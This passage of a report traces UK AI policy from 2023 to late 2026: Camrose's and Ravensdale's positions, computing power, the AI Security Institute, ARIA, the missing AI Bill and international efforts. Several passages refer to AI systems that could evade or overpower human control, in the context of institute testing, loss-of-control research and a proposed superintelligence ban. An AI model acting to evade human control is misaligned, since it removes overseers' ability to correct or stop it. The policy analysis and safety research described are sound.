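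News outlets soon reported that the government was moving faster towards regulation. *The future of UK AI regulation*, by the law firm Kennedys, cites a Financial Times report of 15 April that officials were exploring rules for the most powerful models. GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Camrose's department had begun drafting legislation. On 17 April a peer tabled a written question about what the department was doing to draft a law. Parallel Parliament does not name the peer, and nothing connects the question to Ravensdale.

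Camrose replied on 1 May. He repeated the case for "highly targeted binding measures" on the most powerful models and said that the government would not rush to regulate until there was "a mature understanding of risk". He did not say whether drafting had begun. He also did not explain how the government would judge when its understanding was mature, so peers could not tell how close a bill was. The Conservatives lost the general election in July, before the promised update was due.

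### What changed after he left office

As a shadow minister, Camrose soon pressed his successors for the kind of detail Browne had wanted from him. On 29 April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), he asked Lord Vallance, the Labour science minister, about the "scope, timing and purpose" of planned AI legislation. The law firm RPC quotes him in that exchange calling uncertainty over the law "a real challenge" for everyone affected by AI.

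By December 2025, Camrose had joined a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. California Insider named him among more than 100 lawmakers who backed the campaign, and Fortune (2026) reported that the number had passed 125 by July 2026. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists both Camrose, as "Former Minister for AI", and Ravensdale.

This is the clearest change in his position. In May 2024 he made legislation conditional on a mature understanding of risk, and the ControlAI statement has no such condition. In his January 2026 speeches, he does not say whether he thinks anyone has now reached that understanding.

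Camrose gave the first of those speeches on 8 January, in Fairfax's short debate. He recalled that when he took his first university course on AI in 1999, AGI was closer to a thought experiment than a serious possibility. He now thought the technology was moving "far faster than anyone has expected", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In 2023 he had stressed how uncertain the warnings about AGI were, but this time he treated them as a reminder of how fast AI was advancing.

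Camrose first asked for a shared international definition of AGI, without which he thought regulation would always lag behind what AI could do. He is right that governments and companies use the term for very different things, but a law need not mention AGI. It could apply to models above a certain level of measured ability or computing power, and his own department had planned its binding measures around "highly capable general purpose" models. Getting every country to agree on a definition could easily take longer than writing such a law.

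Camrose also said that AI needed to remain aligned with human goals, and admitted that nobody knew what this meant in practice or how to turn it into enforceable rules. He thought the AI Security Institute was well placed to lead that work internationally. His view is close to Ravensdale's hope that a public research body would begin to solve AI safety problems, although Camrose did not propose a new organisation or more money.

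Camrose's emphasis on international action had hardly changed. In October 2023 he had told Viscount Colville of Culross, a Crossbencher, that Britain could not ban deepfake technology alone because developers could be anywhere. On 26 January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, in a supplementary question following Lord Hunt of Kings Heath's oral question. He said regulation would have to be global and asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together (Parallel Parliament). The argument is stronger for superintelligence than for deepfakes, because Britain can restrict how websites show deepfakes to British users, as Camrose acknowledged in December 2023, but a superintelligence could do harm in Britain without being offered for sale there.

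Viscount Camrose ended his speech of 8 January by quoting, "somewhat unwillingly", Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He said that for some countries and organisations, the incentives to move fast outweigh the incentives to move safely. Ravensdale had raised much the same problem in July 2023, just after Camrose finished speaking.

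## What has happened since to the things he asked for?

Funding and computing power have advanced much further than legislation. By December 2026 Britain had far more public computing power for AI than when Ravensdale spoke, and three public bodies were each doing part of the work he had wanted "ARIA-AI" to do. The White Paper's five principles still had no statutory force, and the government had not introduced an AI Bill.

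### Computing power

In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved the £800 million exascale machine at Edinburgh and £500 million of planned spending on the AI research resource. It said the Conservatives had announced both without providing the money. Camrose had cited these two projects in his answer to Ravensdale.

Ministers revived the project in June 2025, with up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer on the same site. That month Lord Taylor of Warwick, not Ravensdale, asked what the machine would do for AI and when it would be ready, according to UK Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025). No source found shows that the supercomputer was running by December 2026, the end of the original target year.

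The research resource did better. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Each can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision that AI training needs. If it ran at between a third and a half of top speed and had no other users, the whole machine could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in roughly three to four months. That is about three such models a year, and Ravensdale expected only one. But GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and the leading companies have since moved on to much larger training runs. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the research resource twentyfold by 2030.

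### Three bodies in place of one

Ravensdale wanted one organisation to pursue both AI safety and a competitive advantage for Britain. The government has split those aims.

| Body | Purpose | Independence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ARIA-AI", as proposed | Safety research and competitive advantage | Like ARIA's | He cited £1 billion a year at DeepMind as a comparison |
| AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models and safety research | Part of government | About £65 million a year, on the 2023 plan |
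| Sovereign AI Unit | Backing British AI companies | Part of government | About £500 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe | ARIA's own | £59 million |

The AI Security Institute's work comes closest to what Ravensdale asked for on safety. Baroness Lloyd told peers on 29 January 2026 that one of the institute's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute also supports the Alignment Project, a consortium that is distributing £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. Ravensdale's doubts about doing this kind of work inside government now look too pessimistic, since the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

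In the same debate Lord Tarassenko pointed out that the institute's tests depend on voluntary agreements with AI companies, and he wanted the government to consider compelling them to open up their models. But Lord Leong, a government whip who often answers on AI, had said on 22 January that the institute did "all the necessary tests" before companies released products (Parallel Parliament, 2026). No body can guarantee that if a company is free to refuse. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British AI law.

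The Sovereign AI Unit is responsible for the other half of what Ravensdale asked for. Leong described its purpose as securing Britain's ability to "access, shape and, where necessary, control critical AI capabilities". It does this mainly by backing start-ups. When a peer asked in November 2025 whether Britain should build its own large language model, the minister said the unit could support one but would concentrate on areas of British strength, such as narrow models for defence or drug discovery. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports the exchange without naming the speakers. Baroness Kidron told Leong on 8 January that British AI companies kept complaining to her that American firms dominated the unit's discussions (Parallel Parliament).

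ARIA has partly met Ravensdale's fallback request for more money and an AI focus within the existing agency. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, about 7% of the agency's initial £800 million budget, funds researchers who want to use mathematical models of the world to prove that an AI system's actions will stay within agreed limits. ARIA started the programme without ministers giving it a set mission, which is slight evidence against Ravensdale's view that AI was a reason to give it one.

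Only the safety spending addresses the tail risk he based his argument on, and it is the smaller part. The Sovereign AI Unit's budget is more than 30 times the size of the alignment fund and several times the size of ARIA's programme. Even so, all this spending is a real change from July 2023, when the taskforce had barely started work.

### The five principles and the missing AI Bill

The Conservatives lost power before they could give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the White Paper's principles, and Labour has not created one. Lord Holmes introduced a new version of his private member's bill on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after the first reading, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in April 2026. In January 2026, Leong still spoke of "empowering existing regulators" to apply principles such as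 safety and fairness, but without the duty, a regulator breaks no law by giving them little weight.

Labour's 2024 manifesto had made a narrower, tougher promise to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Camrose questioned Lord Vallance, then science minister, about this on 29 April 2025. Another peer later cited Vallance's answer and asked when the government would consult on "advanced general intelligence and superintelligence models". Parallel Parliament does not name that peer, but Ravensdale's record of written questions rules him out.

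Ministers' answers on timing then grew vaguer.

| Date | Who asked | What the minister said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Not named | Vallance: a consultation "in due course" | Parallel Parliament |
| 2 July 2025 | Not named | Vallance: a consultation "later this year" | Parallel Parliament |
| 17 November 2025 | Probably Lord Holmes, from the interests declared | "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" | Westminster Brief |
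| 22 January 2026 | Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick | Leong: no timetable | Parallel Parliament |
| 26 January 2026 | Lord Clement-Jones | Lloyd: an update "should and when" a consultation came | Parallel Parliament |

Clement-Jones complained on that last occasion that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law in 18 months. No consultation on an AI Bill appears to have been published since.

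Ministers gave several reasons for leaving AI to existing regulators. Lloyd said AI is a general-purpose technology and each regulator best understands the risks in its own sector. Leong added that existing law already applies when, for example, an AI system helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Speaking personally, he thought a single AI Bill covering everything would be very difficult because it might miss something.

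These are good reasons not to write a special law for recruitment software, but they do not address superintelligence, which could become dangerous inside a developer's data centre before any business used it. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether regulating use gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI, and Leong replied that the government was still working out which level to regulate. Vallance had already accepted much of the point in his answer of 23 June 2025. He said existing regulators should handle "the vast majority" of AI systems, but that advanced ones posed distinct risks and the government was drawing up legislative proposals for them.

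The government sounded less confident in the second half of 2026. In January, when Lord Browne asked Lloyd to assure peers that existing structures were adequate, she described efforts to improve regulators' skills. By September a government spokesperson was saying that "we should not assume" the framework would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the AI minister called frontier AI a question of national security and of "democratic power", Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

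The government took a more concrete step on 19 October, when it tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The powers would apply where a model was a critical supplier to, for example, an energy company. That would be the first real movement towards the binding rules Labour promised, but it would come through cyber security and would not cover a dangerous model that no essential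 service used. The bill was still before Parliament on 24 November, when MPs voted on changes from the Lords (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026).

A general AI law seems further off. On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). In 2023 Camrose also wanted to wait, but because nobody understood the risks well enough.

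Smith cites figures that help to test it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain does not, yet the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher. Other rules, such as those on data protection, may explain some of that gap. Reynolds has a fair point if a delayed model is one that British companies urgently need to defend their networks, but the figures do not suggest that a law aimed at a few developers would leave Britain without frontier AI.

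### International rules

Ravensdale hoped the 2023 summit would lead to the co-operation he thought essential. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries agreed a declaration on AI risks, and in Seoul in May 2024 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. Sixty countries signed a declaration in Paris in February 2025, but Britain did not, as Clement-Jones reminded the House. Another summit followed in Delhi a year later. None of these meetings produced a binding limit on the development of advanced AI.

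There has been more progress on the technical side. Since December 2025 the AI Security Institute has co-ordinated a network that works on methods for testing AI and includes the United States, the EU and Kenya. Britain helped shape a Council of Europe convention that would require it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. On 3 February 2026 Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify it, and Leong gave no date (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

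The government now wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree common safeguards before it introduces a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ravensdale had asked for both at once, so this plan takes up one of his requests but delays the other.

### Did policy change, or only the wording?

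In 2023, Camrose treated superintelligence as a danger that was hard to quantify. Labour ministers have spoken of it more plainly. In an answer on 7 November 2025, Lloyd wrote that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament). She repeated the sentence on 12 November, in reply to a question about powers over superintelligent AI, and on 17 December, in reply to Lord Robathan. The published copies of the two November questions do not show who asked them.

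The repeated sentence committed Lloyd to very little. The 7 November question was whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of superintelligent AI and national security. Lloyd described the AI Security Institute's work but did not say whether such an assessment existed.

Leong went further on timing on 3 February 2026, when Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government thought superintelligence would arrive. He replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Berger thanked him for indicating that it was expected within a couple of years, which was more than he had said. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, told the House that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Neither Leong nor Ranger gave a source.

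Berger asked when regulation would follow, and Leong replied, "We will legislate where necessary." Camrose had said nearly the same in July 2023, when he told the House that the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed", although Leong had just said that some experts expected AI to overtake people within four years. Tarassenko then proposed an expert working group on the pace of progress towards superintelligence, and Leong answered by describing the tests that the institute already ran.

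Until the autumn of 2026, ministers had changed their wording on superintelligence far more than their position on regulating it. The exception is the AI Security Institute, which Labour inherited and has kept. Its research on loss of control is a practical response that did not exist when Ravensdale spoke.

### What Ravensdale has done himself

Ravensdale did not speak in any of the Lords exchanges on advanced AI in January and early February 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the 8 January debate by asking the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Leong agreed to none of these. Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town, a Labour peer, asked the oral question on 22 January.

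In the debate of 29 January on Hunt's call for an international moratorium, several peers accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought the United States would not co-operate under President Trump. Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea develop the technology first. Hunt replied that states had agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons in equally bad times. Ravensdale, who had also cited a nuclear precedent in 2023, did not speak in the debate.

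His only known public act on the subject since 2023 has been to support ControlAI's campaign statement. It says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Both points go beyond his 2023 speech, in which he presented superintelligence as an unlikely disaster worth insuring against and requested no binding rules other than the five general principles.

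ControlAI gives no date for his signature. He is 32nd on its list of about 120 names. ControlAI does not say how the list is ordered, but if it is in order of signing, he signed before the campaign passed 100 supporters, which TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported on 9 December 2025. A more cautious estimate is that he signed before the end of July 2026, when Fortune reported a total higher than the number of names on this list.

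Signing the statement did not commit him to ControlAI's later and much stronger proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban the development of AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overpowering or evading human authorities, and would restrict steps towards such systems. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action*, reports that the government refused to back the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and this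 one is not known to have gone further.

Ravensdale's votes provide no firm evidence about what has happened to his requests. On 26 October 2026 he voted for an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Lords rejected the amendment by 165 to 95, and UK Parliament's voting record does not describe what it would have done. Sobel had earlier proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the same bill, with powers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency and a legal definition of superintelligence (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). In an article for PoliticsHome, he also urged the Lords to take it up that autumn. The evidence found does not show that peers voted on Sobel's proposal that day, or that Ravensdale's vote concerned superintelligence.
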